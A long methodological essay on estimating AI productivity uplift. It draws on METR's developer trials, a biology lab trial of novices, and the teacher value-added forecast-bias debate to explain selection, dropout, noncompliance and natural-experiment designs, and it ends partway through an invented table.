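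The other 47 people had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on long design and coding problems from two benchmarks, usually one problem each, and were randomly assigned to work with or without access to AI. If the researchers divided people evenly between the benchmarks and conditions, each comparison had about 12 people on each side. Groups of that size differ at baseline by more than half a standard deviation about 22% of the time by chance. Most people did only one problem, so the researchers also had no earlier result for them to adjust for.

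Since the groups differed in both background and tasks, comparing them cannot show which kind of novice gains more from AI. If uplift was smaller on the coding problems, the programmers may have needed less help, or the models may have been worse at those problems. For one set of problems, the researchers also gave participants the key scientific paper, which probably helped the control group most and left less for AI to add. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to give the coding problems to some of the people without technical training and the written questions to some of the programmers.

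Neither chance imbalance nor the fixed order is likely to explain a fourfold difference, so AI very probably helped these novices a great deal. The exact multiple is less reliable because it depends on how hard the control group tried, and most participants who answered written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Someone with little reason to persist may abandon a difficult internet search but still ask a model, because asking is easy. Part of the measured uplift would then come from saved effort, and a determined person without AI might close some of the gap.

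## Refusals, withheld tasks and dropouts in randomised trials

Randomisation makes two groups comparable at the point of assignment, but it does not control who agrees to take part or who stays to the end. In AI trials, those choices often depend partly on how much people expect AI to help them.

Selection before randomisation changes whom the result describes. If half of those invited refuse and the tool saves the rest an hour a day, that figure is right for the people in the trial, though those who refused might have saved three hours. Selection after randomisation biases the comparison between the groups. If the slowest people in the control group quit once they learn they can't use AI, the control group looks faster than it should, and the estimate is wrong even for the people who joined.

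### Developers who did not want to work without AI

METR ran into both problems when it repeated its trial of experienced open-source developers, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. In early 2025, METR had found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. It started the new trial in August 2025 to see how better tools had changed this effect.

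METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, who had a median of 10 years' experience. Ten of them had been in the early-2025 trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As in the early-2025 trial, METR randomised whether developers could use AI on each task, but it cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50.

| Developers | Estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
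| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 from the early-2025 trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero. The move from +19% to −18% is not a reliable measure of how much the tools improved, because only 10 of the original 16 developers returned and developers had become choosier about which tasks they submitted. METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

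After coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spread during 2025, more developers said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks they had chosen. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The early-2025 trial may have had some of this problem too. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that there had been a selection effect.

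### Why METR thinks its estimate is too low

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, so the average saving is

(60 × 10% + 40 × 60%) / 100 = 30%

She withholds three-quarters of the tasks on which AI saves 60%, because she would hate to do them by hand. The trial then gets 60 tasks of one kind and 10 of the other:

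(60 × 10% + 10 × 60%) / 70 = 17%

A perfect trial would give 17%, which is correct for the tasks she submitted but not for her job. If thousands of developers behaved the same way, the confidence interval would be very narrow around 17% and exclude the 30% that an employer probably wants to know.

METR therefore considers its estimates likely to be lower bounds on the true speed-up. This argument works only if developers have some idea of which tasks AI helps with most. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since developers in the early-2025 trial expected AI to save 24% of their time and it slowed them down. But developers can misjudge AI's average effect and still be right that it helps more with one task than another.

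*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), examines this using METR's published data. AI sped developers up by an estimated 6% across all tasks, 12% on tasks where they had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The larger speed-up on tasks with larger predicted savings supports METR's argument, but only weakly, because TFD deliberately picked a cut-off that gave a large difference and did not estimate the uncertainty.

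TFD also made a rough adjustment for missing tasks and developers. It assumes that half of each stayed out, that the missing tasks resemble those with large predicted savings, and that the missing developers resemble the one with the largest estimated speed-up in the sample, 25%. This raises the overall speed-up from 6% to about 20%. TFD doesn't offer this as a best guess and says that no such method can truly correct for tasks nobody submitted.

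The 20% could be too low, because finishing a task in 2 hours instead of 20 saves 90% of the time, far more than we would estimate from the submitted tasks. It could also be too high, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks, and they may have withheld a much smaller share of their tasks. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

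The pay cut makes the refusals harder to interpret, because some developers who refused $50 an hour might have accepted $150. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but pay fell at about the same time as the tools improved, so the trial cannot separate the effects of pay and expectations.

Other problems could push the estimate either way. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also reported that the quality of their work depended on whether they could use AI. Comparing times would understate AI's benefit if they wrote more tests and documentation with it, and overstate the benefit if they accepted worse code. METR's "lower bound" therefore rests on a judgement that withheld tasks and absent developers affect the estimate more than these other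 problems do.

### Principals who declined

Rothstein made a similar objection to the Los Angeles experiment, in which Kane and Staiger randomly assigned classes within 78 pairs of teachers. Most principals had declined to take part, and he suggested they might be the ones with specialist teachers. If one teacher is especially good with struggling readers, a principal who assigns classes at random loses the benefit of sending those readers to her.

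Such schools sort pupils most deliberately, so value-added is also most likely to be misleading there. The experiment could be a fair test for the teachers who took part and still reveal little about the schools that refused. In both this experiment and METR's, the people with the most to lose from random assignment had the most reason to refuse. If Rothstein's guess is right, the schools' refusals made value-added look more accurate than it was across the district. METR's refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was.

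Researchers can at least record which tasks are missing from a trial. METR's developers could have listed every task they planned to do, including those they wanted to withhold, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Comparing the withheld tasks with the rest would show how unusual they were, though not how long they would actually have taken.

Unequal odds might bring some of those tasks back. A developer who refuses to do half her tasks without AI may agree to do a tenth of them. If p is the share of tasks that allow AI, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly proportional to

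1 / [p(1 − p)]

The variance is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at equal odds and about 11 when p is 0.9, so the trial would need 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision. That may be worthwhile, since collecting more tasks can reduce noise but can't make up for tasks that never enter the trial. The analyst would have to compare tasks that had the same odds, or weight tasks to account for their different odds.

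### METR's alternatives

METR listed six ways to continue studying developers' productivity and stated the main drawbacks of using questionnaires and of assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The other drawbacks in the table are inferences from how each approach works.

| Approach | What it could improve | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people may accept a brief period without AI | More money per hour, and little time to see the effects of practice |
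| The same fixed task for everyone | Developers cannot choose which tasks to submit | The task may not resemble their usual work |
| Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for all tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More developers may refuse, and estimates are less precise |
| Records of ordinary AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | People again choose when to use it |
| Questionnaires and time-use studies | They can include people who would refuse a trial | People have to imagine their work without AI |
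| Tests of AI agents working alone | No need to recruit developers | They do not measure how people perform with AI |

METR has already tried several of these. In February 2026, a week before the list appeared, METR's Amy Deng examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from the group's technical staff to see whether such records could put an upper limit on productivity gains. Transcripts show what people did with an agent, but a researcher still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without one, and whether anyone would have done it at all.

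Survey designers can ask participants how AI affects the value of their work instead of its speed, though the answers are still guesses. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR expects questions about speed to give higher estimates. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the dashboard matters little to the project.

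Nobody in the fixed-task pilot that METR reported in November 2026 had to work without AI, which removed the main reason developers gave for refusing. But METR made recruitment easier partly by changing the question to how much a newer model adds to an older one.

### Unfinished tasks

Some developers in the late-2025 trial submitted tasks but did not finish them after learning that they could not use AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. This is selection after randomisation, and it can bias the result even for the tasks that developers were willing to submit.

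Suppose half the tasks in a trial take 2 hours without AI and half take 10, and AI cuts both times in half. With AI, developers finish everything, in 3 hours on average. Without AI, the true average is 6 hours, but they give up on half of the long tasks. For every 100 tasks in the no-AI condition, 50 take 2 hours and 25 take 10, while the other 25 have no recorded time:

(50 × 2 + 25 × 10) / 75 = 4.7 hours

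Comparing 3 hours with 4.7 gives a saving of 36%, when the true saving is 50%.

Adjusting for the developers' forecasts can help. If they knew in advance which tasks were long, the analyst can compare long tasks with other long tasks and recover the 50%. But people may abandon a task because it turns out to be harder than they forecast. Adjusting for forecasts can't correct for those missing tasks, so the remaining no-AI tasks are still easier than the ones originally assigned.

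### People who left the laboratory trial

Active Site's trial of novices in a biology laboratory lasted eight weeks, so some people left or missed sessions. In their main analysis, Hong and colleagues kept all 153 people in their randomly assigned groups and counted a task as not completed if the person left before finishing it. They also analysed the 128 people who met an attendance rule, which for nearly everyone meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

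The choice mattered only for the cell-culture task, in which participants had to keep human cells alive and growing.

| People in the analysis | Success with AI | Success without AI | Difference | P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone randomised | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Full attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |

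AI had a statistically significant effect at the usual 0.05 threshold among people who attended fully, but not among all participants. The result for full attenders is weaker evidence, because participants had already spent time with or without AI when they decided whether to keep coming. It is easier to publicise, though, and may seem more relevant because these people had the whole treatment.

In a hypothetical trial, AI has no effect on how well people do if they stay, but it keeps struggling people from quitting. Each group has 50 able people, 80% of whom succeed, and 50 struggling people, 20% of whom succeed if they stay. With AI, all 100 stay and 50 succeed. Without it, 25 of the struggling people leave, and 45 of the remaining 75 succeed. Among those who stay, the success rate is 50% with AI and 60% without, so AI appears harmful. Among everyone randomised, the rate is 50% with AI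 and 45% without. AI produced five more successes because it kept more people in the trial.

The real trial shows no obvious sign of anything so serious. Subtracting one row of the table from the other gives the results for the people the attendance rule excluded. Of these, 2 of 13 succeeded with AI and 2 of 12 without it, so the two groups lost similar numbers of people, with similar success rates. But those who left the AI group may still have differed from those who left the control group in ways that would have affected later results.

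The attendance rule also admitted anyone who had completed all five tasks, even if they then stopped coming. Inclusion in the analysis could therefore depend partly on a participant's success. At most nine people can have qualified this way, because only nine completed the core sequence of three tasks. An independent committee applied the rule without knowing who had used AI, so it couldn't deliberately favour one group, but AI could still have affected who attended.

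Both P-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. The researchers had chosen these tests in advance. Two-sided tests, which can also detect harm, would roughly double both values and leave the result for full attenders right at the 0.05 threshold.

The finding that people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner also depends on the assumption that dropouts would otherwise have progressed at about the same rate as those who stayed. This is because the researchers stopped counting people when they left instead of treating them as failures.

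### Bounds on the missing results

How to treat dropouts depends on the research question. If it is how many people complete a task when they have access to AI, anyone who gave up counts as not completing it, so no result is missing. If it is how many would have succeeded had everyone attended fully, the results of those who left are unknown, but researchers can work out the best and worst cases.

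In the cell-culture task, 11 people with AI and 10 without it failed the attendance rule and had not succeeded. Assume that everyone who did succeed would still have done so. The case least favourable to AI is that all 11 would have failed and all 10 would have succeeded:

53/77 − 52/76 = 0.4 percentage points

In the most favourable case, all 11 would have succeeded and all 10 would have failed:

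64/77 − 42/76 = 27.9 percentage points

These bounds need no assumption about why people left. They are wide even though only about one person in six failed the attendance rule, and they don't yet account for chance differences between the randomly assigned groups. If a third of each group had left, the bounds would span about 67 points.

A method from the economist David Lee gives much narrower bounds for people who would attend fully in either group. It assumes that access to AI can change attendance in only one direction. Full attendance was 84.2% without AI and 83.1% with it, so the assumption here is that AI may have led a few people to leave but led nobody to stay who would otherwise have left. On that assumption, about one of the control group's full attenders would have left if assigned to AI. Removing that person, as either a success or a failure, puts the difference between 16 and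 18 points, again before allowing for chance.

That range is reassuring only if the assumption holds. If AI discouraged ten people from staying and encouraged nine others to stay, attendance would be almost equal in the two groups, but the full attenders could still be quite different. Close attendance rates make bias less likely but don't rule it out.

### When people do not follow their assignment

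Participants can also stay in a trial but not follow their assignment. Suppose 80% of the people assigned to AI use it, 10% of the control group use it against the rules, and the AI group scores 5 points higher on average. The intention-to-treat estimate is 5 points, which is the effect of being assigned to AI. To estimate the effect of using AI, researchers can classify participants by whether they would use it in each group.

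| What a person would do | Share | Effect of assignment on their AI use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use AI in either group | 10% | None |
| Avoid AI in either group | 20% | None |
| Use AI only if assigned to it | 70% | They use AI instead of working without it |

The shares come from the trial itself. The 10% of the control group who use AI would presumably use it if allowed, and the 20% of the AI group who ignore it would presumably ignore it if forbidden. Because chance formed the groups, both should contain the same mix. All of the 5-point difference must then come from the remaining 70%:

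effect of AI on those whose use changed = 5 / (0.80 − 0.10) = 7.1 points

Kane and colleagues used the same kind of calculation for pupils who did not stay with their assigned teacher.

The calculation assumes that assignment affects scores only through AI use. This could fail if learning that they can't have AI discourages people in the control group. If this lowered every score in the control group by 2 points, only 3 of the 5 points would come from using AI, and the correct answer would be 4.3 points. People who have AI may also try harder because they expect to do well. Researchers can't easily keep participants from knowing whether they are talking to an AI model, and the specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considered such expectations a problem for uplift studies.

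Another assumption is that nobody does the opposite of what the assignment encourages, such as using AI only when it is forbidden. One person's assignment must not affect anyone else's result, and the assignment must change AI use by a clear margin. If 50% of one group and 45% of the other used AI, researchers would divide the difference between the groups' average results by 0.05, which would multiply any error in that difference by 20.

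The formula also treats use as all or nothing. Someone in the control group who asks a chatbot one question counts the same as someone in the AI group who works with it all day. If the control group's use is mostly light, the true difference in use is larger than 70 points, and 7.1 overstates the effect.

Even when every assumption holds, the 7.1 points apply only to people whose use of AI the assignment changed. People who would use AI despite a ban may gain more from it, and those who wouldn't use it even if assigned to may gain less. So a company that wants to require everyone to use AI can't assume the 7.1 points apply to all its staff.

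The correction would make little difference in the laboratory trial. Two people in the AI group withdrew within 48 hours without using the models, and four people in the control group admitted using AI, two of them only once. Treating each of those four as a full user raises the cell-culture difference from 13.6 to 14.7 points. Seven others in the control group gave no answer, and if all seven had used AI, the difference would be 16.4 points. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty from chance, since the 95% interval for the original difference ran from −2 to 28 points.

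### Control groups that use AI

One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in AI trials than in drug trials. A patient in a control group probably can't get an experimental drug elsewhere, whereas someone barred from using AI in a laboratory can open a chatbot at home. If AI adds 10 points for everyone who uses it and 30% of the control group secretly use it, the measured difference falls to 7 points. In a trial of whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology, this error would make the model look safer than it is.

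Help from AI can also reach people who never use it. Someone in the control group may learn a technique from a friend in the AI group, especially when the groups share a classroom or an office. Asking the control group about its AI use won't reveal this, and dividing the estimated effect by the difference in use won't correct for it.

Active Site took precautions against both problems. The researchers put the two groups in separate rooms, supplied their laptops and phones, and blocked AI tools for the control group on the devices and the network. Participants were not supposed to study the tasks at home, but nobody could fully check this over eight weeks.

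Some of the researchers interviewed proposed monitoring the control group and removing anyone who uses AI. This has the same weakness as the analysis of full attenders, because it removes people for something they did after assignment. If struggling people are the most likely to cheat, removing them leaves a stronger control group and makes AI look less useful, but if the most ambitious people are, removing them makes AI look more useful. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report the results without the rule-breakers separately. Hong and colleagues did this, and leaving out the four people who admitted using AI changed none of the study's conclusions.

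An amnesty at the end of a trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay, gives researchers better information to correct for cheating. A bonus for good results encourages participants to try as hard as people with a real goal would, but it also gives the control group a reason to use AI. Short, supervised trials make cheating harder but show less about what people could do with AI over several months.

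## Natural experiments: teachers who change schools and AI tools released in stages

Schools and employers usually keep performance records even on people who refuse to join a trial or drop out of one. Researchers can learn from those records when an outside event changes who gets a particular teacher or tool. If the event is unrelated to how well people would otherwise have performed, it works much like random assignment. Researchers call this a natural experiment.

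Teachers create many such events because they often change grades or schools. In the New York City records that Chetty and colleagues used to measure forecast bias, 30% of teachers taught a different grade in the same school the following year, 6% moved to a different school in the district and 6% left the district. AI companies and employers create similar events when they release a tool in stages, replace a model or have an outage.

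### When a highly rated teacher leaves

Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes of equal size, and one of the teachers leaves. Her replacement's value-added, estimated from classes he taught in other years, is 0.3 standard deviations higher than hers. If the estimates are right and next year's pupils are like this year's, the average score for the whole grade should rise by 0.3/3 = 0.1 standard deviations. If it rises by only 0.08, λ is 0.08/0.1 = 0.8 and the forecast bias is 20%.

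Chetty and colleagues made this comparison for tens of thousands of combinations of school, grade, subject and year, using the equation

change in average score = a + λ × (change in teachers' average estimated value-added) + e

Here e is everything else that changed between the two years. The estimate of λ is right on average if those other changes are unrelated to the changes in staff.

They averaged scores over the whole grade because a principal who gives the new teacher the best pupils changes the class averages but not the grade average. They also estimated each teacher's value-added without using either of the two years they were comparing. Otherwise, a class that happened to score well would raise both the teacher's estimate and the grade average, and the two would move together even if teachers made no difference.

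The main remaining danger is that pupils change at the same time as teachers. A neighbourhood that is getting richer might attract both stronger pupils and better teachers. Chetty and colleagues argue that most year-to-year staff changes have causes like maternity leave or a spouse's new job, and that few families would move because one teacher left.

### The results in New York

The records covered about 2.5 million pupils and 18 million tests in grades 3 to 8 between 1989 and 2009. When a teacher whose value-added was in the top 5% of new arrivals joined a grade, pupils' average gain in that grade rose by 0.035 standard deviations. The predicted rise was 0.042, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.34). Gains also fell when highly rated teachers left and rose when low-rated teachers left.

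Using all the staff changes, Chetty and colleagues estimated λ at 0.974, a forecast bias of 2.6%. The 95% confidence interval included a bias of up to 9.1%. This estimate accounts for anything that affected the whole district in a given year. When they also accounted for anything that affected a whole school in a given year, such as a new principal, the estimated bias was 4.3%. The randomised experiments with teachers had not ruled out much larger errors.

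They then repeated the test with simpler value-added models.

| What the model controls for | Forecast bias |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier scores and many characteristics of pupils, classes and schools | 2.6% |
| Each pupil's earlier scores in mathematics and English | 4.8% |
| Each pupil's earlier score in the same subject only | 10.2% |
| All the characteristics, but no earlier scores | 45.4% |
| Only grade and year | 65.6% |

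Controlling for earlier scores accounts for nearly all of the reduction in bias. An analyst who compares AI users with non-users after adjusting for job title, seniority and office, but not for past performance, is using controls like those in the fourth row. The size of the bias could be quite different at a firm, though. Chetty and colleagues suspect that earlier scores work so well because large schools assign students to classes based mainly on those scores and related factors, whereas managers may hand out AI licences for reasons that no performance record captures.

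### Staff changes and last year's scores

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis with records from North Carolina and got almost the same main result. After allowing for school-wide changes, he estimated λ at 1.030, compared with 0.957 in New York. But he objected that the staff changes weren't a valid natural experiment.

As in his 2010 work, Rothstein ran a placebo test on pupils' earlier scores. For each one-point rise in the average value-added of a grade's teachers, the new pupils' earlier scores were 0.144 points higher than those of the previous year's pupils (standard error 0.021). Stronger pupils seemed to be arriving along with better teachers, so the teachers were getting too much credit for the pupils' later scores. When he controlled for the change in earlier scores, λ fell from 1.030 to 0.933.

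He traced much of the problem to missing teachers. The method estimates each teacher's value-added without using the two years being compared, so it needs data from at least one other year. The main New York analysis left out teachers who appear in the records for only one year, along with their pupils. Stronger pupils tend to get better teachers, so leaving out a strong teacher's class lowers both the grade's average value-added and its average score, which makes value-added look more accurate than it is. Averaging over the whole grade was supposed to remove the effect of this sorting, but it can't if some classes are missing.

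Rothstein put the missing classes back and assumed their teachers were average. This lowered λ to 0.904, and controlling for earlier scores as well lowered it to 0.860. Other adjustments for the pupils gave figures between 0.83 and 0.90. His preferred estimate is around 0.85, a forecast bias of 15%.

### Why earlier scores may be a bad placebo

In their reply, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) argued that earlier scores can't serve as a placebo because researchers use those scores to estimate value-added.

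Suppose a school's mathematics lessons happened to match the 1993 test unusually well, raising scores in every grade that year. This also raises the estimated value-added of a fifth-grade teacher who was there in 1993. If she leaves after the 1994 school year and her replacement comes from a school without this advantage, the estimated value-added of the fifth-grade staff falls between 1994 and 1995. Fifth-graders' scores from the previous year also fall, because the 1994 fifth-graders took the 1993 test in fourth grade and the 1995 fifth-graders did not. The placebo test then fails even if both groups of pupils are equally able and the estimate of λ is correct.

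Chetty and colleagues simulated schools that assigned pupils to teachers at random, with a true λ of 1. The placebo test still gave a slope of 0.138, close to Rothstein's 0.144.

They also tested the explanation on the New York data, where the slope was 0.171. Teachers who change grades within a school are the most likely to cause a false link, because they were there in the same lucky years as its pupils and may even have taught the same children the year before. When the researchers excluded staff changes involving such teachers, the slope fell to 0.031. If the original slope had reflected stronger pupils, λ should also have fallen, from 0.957 to roughly 0.957 − 0.66 × (0.171 − 0.031) = 0.865, because about two-thirds of a difference in earlier scores normally carries over to the next year. Instead, λ rose to 0.968. This is the best evidence in the exchange that the link with earlier scores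 was mostly an artefact, at least in New York.

The explanation doesn't cover everything, because Rothstein also ran a placebo test with no scores in the outcome. He predicted how well pupils would do from facts such as their age, ethnicity and eligibility for free school lunches, which a lucky test year cannot change. Pupils with higher predicted performance still arrived along with higher-rated teachers. The slope was only 0.035, but that was about four times its standard error of 0.009. The link disappeared when he put the missing classes back, so it supports his argument about missing teachers more than a general claim that better staff and better pupils arrive together. The New York team had found no such link using parents' income and other facts from tax records.

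### The missing teachers

Assuming that teachers with missing data are average can also cause errors. In New York, the value-added of teachers who leave a grade correlates at about 0.2 with that of their replacements, partly because some schools attract better staff than others. When a weak teacher leaves, her replacement will probably be somewhat weak too. If researchers have no data on the replacement and assume he is average, they overstate how much the teaching has improved. Scores then rise by less than predicted, so the researchers underestimate λ.

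Chetty and colleagues considered a simple case in which the replacement's value-added is always missing. If ρ is the correlation between teachers in the same school and the true λ is 1, the estimate is 1 − ρ, or 0.8 when ρ is 0.2. In a more realistic simulation, with 20% of teachers missing at random, the estimate was about 0.93. Rothstein had doubted that such a weak correlation would matter much. The simulation suggests that it does, although the 7-point error is smaller than the falls of 10 points in New York and 16 points in North Carolina when researchers filled in the missing values.

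In *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger applied the method in a third place, using records that covered seven school years, about 58,000 teachers and more than half a million pupils. Kane and Staiger had also worked on the randomised experiments with teachers. The table gives results from all three places, accounting for district-wide or state-wide changes but not for school-wide ones.

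| | New York | North Carolina | Los Angeles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of teacher data missing | 16% | 27% | 8% |
| λ, leaving out missing teachers | 0.974 | 1.097 | 1.030 |
| λ, assuming they are average | 0.877 | 0.936 | 0.993 |
| λ, only where no teacher is missing | 0.990 | 1.081 | 0.973 |
| Slope for pupils' earlier scores | 0.226 | 0.231 | 0.268 |

In Los Angeles, where few teachers were missing, the choice of method made little difference. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues also estimated the missing values from teachers' experience and from the results of similar teachers, and λ stayed just below 1. When they excluded teachers who had ever changed grades within a school, the slope for earlier scores fell from 0.268 to 0.049, with a margin of error of 0.11. That range still includes Rothstein's 0.144.

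The estimates in the row for places where no teacher is missing don't depend on how missing values are filled in, and none of them shows forecast bias. Rothstein considers them too imprecise to settle the matter, but their standard errors, between 0.04 and 0.05, are small enough to distinguish 1 from 0.85. A better reason for caution is that they leave out every grade with a short-stay teacher. In New York, only 30% of the combinations of school, grade, subject and year remained, and schools with high staff turnover may sort their pupils differently.

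### What the two sides accept

Rothstein and his opponents agree about the calculations, and each side reproduced the other's main results. They also agree that most of the estimated difference between teachers is real once a model controls for earlier scores. Chetty and colleagues say both sides accept that at least 86% of it is real. That figure comes from one of Rothstein's specifications, and another of his gives 83%.

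Chetty and colleagues still disagree with Rothstein about whether forecast bias is close to zero or around 15%. The evidence now favours a small bias in Los Angeles. It is less clear for North Carolina, where more than a quarter of the teacher data is missing and every way of handling the missing data relies on an assumption that nobody can check. Chetty and colleagues think the difference hardly matters for policy, since a forecast bias of 10% reduces the expected benefit of selecting teachers by value-added by only 10%. Rothstein is more concerned about how the bias could affect particular teachers.

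### Right on average, wrong about individuals

With enough years of data on each teacher, luck averages out and the estimate for a teacher settles at μ + b, where μ is her true effect and b is her teacher-level bias. A teacher who always gets pupils with unusually supportive parents might have a positive b, and more years of data would not remove it.

λ is the slope that best predicts true effects from these estimates. Write V for the variance across teachers and cov for the covariance between μ and b:

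λ = (V(μ) + cov) / (V(μ) + V(b) + 2cov)

| V(μ) | V(b) | cov | λ | Correlation of estimates with true effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1/1.2 = 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8/0.8 = 1 | 0.89 |

The bottom row has no forecast bias, but its individual estimates are as biased as those in the row above and follow teachers' true quality slightly less closely. The covariance is negative, which could happen if principals give the hardest pupils to the best teachers. Strong teachers then look weaker than they are, and weak ones look stronger. This narrows the spread of the estimates by just enough that a teacher rated one point higher is, on average, one point better.

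In their 2014 paper, Chetty and colleagues called this a "knife-edge" case, because λ equals 1 only if the covariance is exactly −V(b). They concluded that estimates without forecast bias were unlikely to have teacher-level bias. But a study can only show that λ is near 1. Rothstein cites Hedwig Horváth's estimate that the correlation between μ and b is −0.3 among North Carolina teachers. With that correlation and V(b) = 0.2, λ is 0.93, which is within the confidence interval for New York. In their 2017 reply, Chetty and colleagues stressed that their method doesn't measure teacher-level bias, and that this bias could be larger than Rothstein suggests.

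Rothstein calculated that if λ is 0.85, as he estimated, and bias is unrelated to true effects, more than a quarter of the teachers rated in the bottom tenth don't belong there, even with unlimited data on each. If bias and true effects are correlated as Horváth estimated, the share is more than a third.

Rescaling doesn't help these teachers. If λ is 0.83, a district can remove the forecast bias by multiplying every estimate by 0.83, but every teacher keeps the same rank. Likewise, a firm that halves all its predictions of AI uplift doesn't change their order.

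### Releasing an AI tool in stages

A firm that gives an AI tool to some offices in April and others in July creates a natural experiment similar to a teacher changing schools. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that uplift researchers use such releases too little. They cost little extra, because companies often can't give a new technology to everybody at once. They also include the workers an employer cares about, and researchers don't need to recruit volunteers.

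The timing of a staged release has to depend on something unrelated to performance. Limited server capacity or a fixed geographic order may qualify. Paskov and colleagues also mention releases by user tier, which seem riskier because customers who pay for early access probably differ from other customers in how much they use AI and how fast they are improving.

The best-known study of this kind, *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, compared how customer-support agents' work changed when they got an AI assistant with how it changed among agents who did not have it yet. Access raised the number of customer issues agents resolved per hour by about 15% on average. The assistant predates ChatGPT, so this figure is a poor guide to what current systems add.

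Like a fixed-effects model, this design removes lasting differences in skill, but not differences in how fast agents were improving. If the employer had started with teams full of new recruits, part of the 15% would be ordinary learning. If it had started with teams that were struggling and about to recover, regression to the mean would add to the estimate. Researchers can check whether early and late groups were improving at the same rate before anyone had the tool. They also need to ask who set the order and why, because comparing earlier trends would miss the effect of a new manager or a training course that arrived with the tool.

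The teacher studies suggest comparing whole offices as well as individuals. Suppose a manager gives an AI tool to 12 of the 30 people in an office. Earlier data suggest that the tool adds 5 cases a week for each user, so the office average should rise by 12 × 5/30 = 2 cases. If it rises by 1.5 more than in offices still waiting for the tool, λ is 1.5/2 = 0.75. It doesn't matter if the manager picked the 12 fastest workers, because the average includes everyone in the office both before and after. The average also captures the effects of any help that users give their colleagues and any extra checking that users create for them.

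As with the missing teachers, the office average is reliable only if it includes everyone. An analyst might drop people who joined after the tool arrived because they have no earlier record. But if the manager gives new recruits the easy cases, dropping them leaves a harder mix of cases in the average, which reintroduces selection bias.

Choosing a comparison group also gets harder as a release goes on. In this invented example, output would have stayed at 20 cases a week without the tool. The tool adds 1 case a week at first and 3 once people have had practice.

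| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offices that get the tool in April | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Offices that get the tool in July | 20 | 20 | 21 |

In April, the early offices gain 1 case and the waiting offices gain none, so comparing them correctly shows a gain of 1 case. In July, the late offices gain 1, but the early offices gain another 2 through practice. An analyst who uses the early offices as the comparison group in July would conclude that the tool lowers output by 1 case. Analysts should therefore compare new users only with people who don't have the tool yet. Once everyone has it, no comparison group remains, so the natural experiment can't show the effects of several years' practice.

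Placebo tests of a staged release can fail for the mechanical reason that Chetty and colleagues described. If a firm predicts each team's gain from its output last winter, then checks whether predicted gains are related to that same output, luck that winter affects both measures and can make them correlated. The test is safer if the firm checks the predictions against output from a well-separated period, or uses facts that luck can't change, such as how long people have worked there.

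### Model upgrades and outages

When a developer replaces a model for all its users on the same day, no users remain on the old model for comparison. Paskov and colleagues point out that this needn't invalidate a randomised trial if it affects all participants alike, though the trial then measures the effect of a changing system. Outside a randomised trial, a researcher can only compare users' performance before and after the upgrade, or compare the change among users with the change among people who don't use the model. Both comparisons measure only how much the new model adds beyond the old one.

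An upgrade may also reach few people if they have to choose it. For example, 11% of novices used Claude Opus 4 in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. If those novices gained 10 points and the rest gained nothing, the average score would rise by 1.1 points, which a researcher could easily miss.

Outages are useful as natural experiments because they take a tool away without warning. But systems may fail because demand is high, and the busiest hours are unusual in other ways. People can also put work off until the tool returns. Suppose a worker normally finishes 10 tasks an hour, but finishes 4 during an hour-long outage and 14 in the next hour as she catches up. If we look only at the outage hour, the tool seems to add 6 tasks an hour, but over the two hours she has lost only 2.

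Even a clean estimate from an outage measures a different effect from an estimate based on a release, because the people who lose the AI tool have been using it for months. They may have learned from it and cope well, or they may be out of practice and do worse than if they had never had it. The loss from an outage could therefore be smaller or larger than the original gain, so a researcher can't infer one from the other. This is less of a problem when a teacher leaves a school, because most of the next year's pupils have never been in her class.

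### Ranking AI tools and their users

A firm that uses several AI tools might estimate each one's uplift from the records of the teams that use it. The four tools below are invented, and their uplift is in cases per week.

| Tool | Estimated uplift | True uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 8 |

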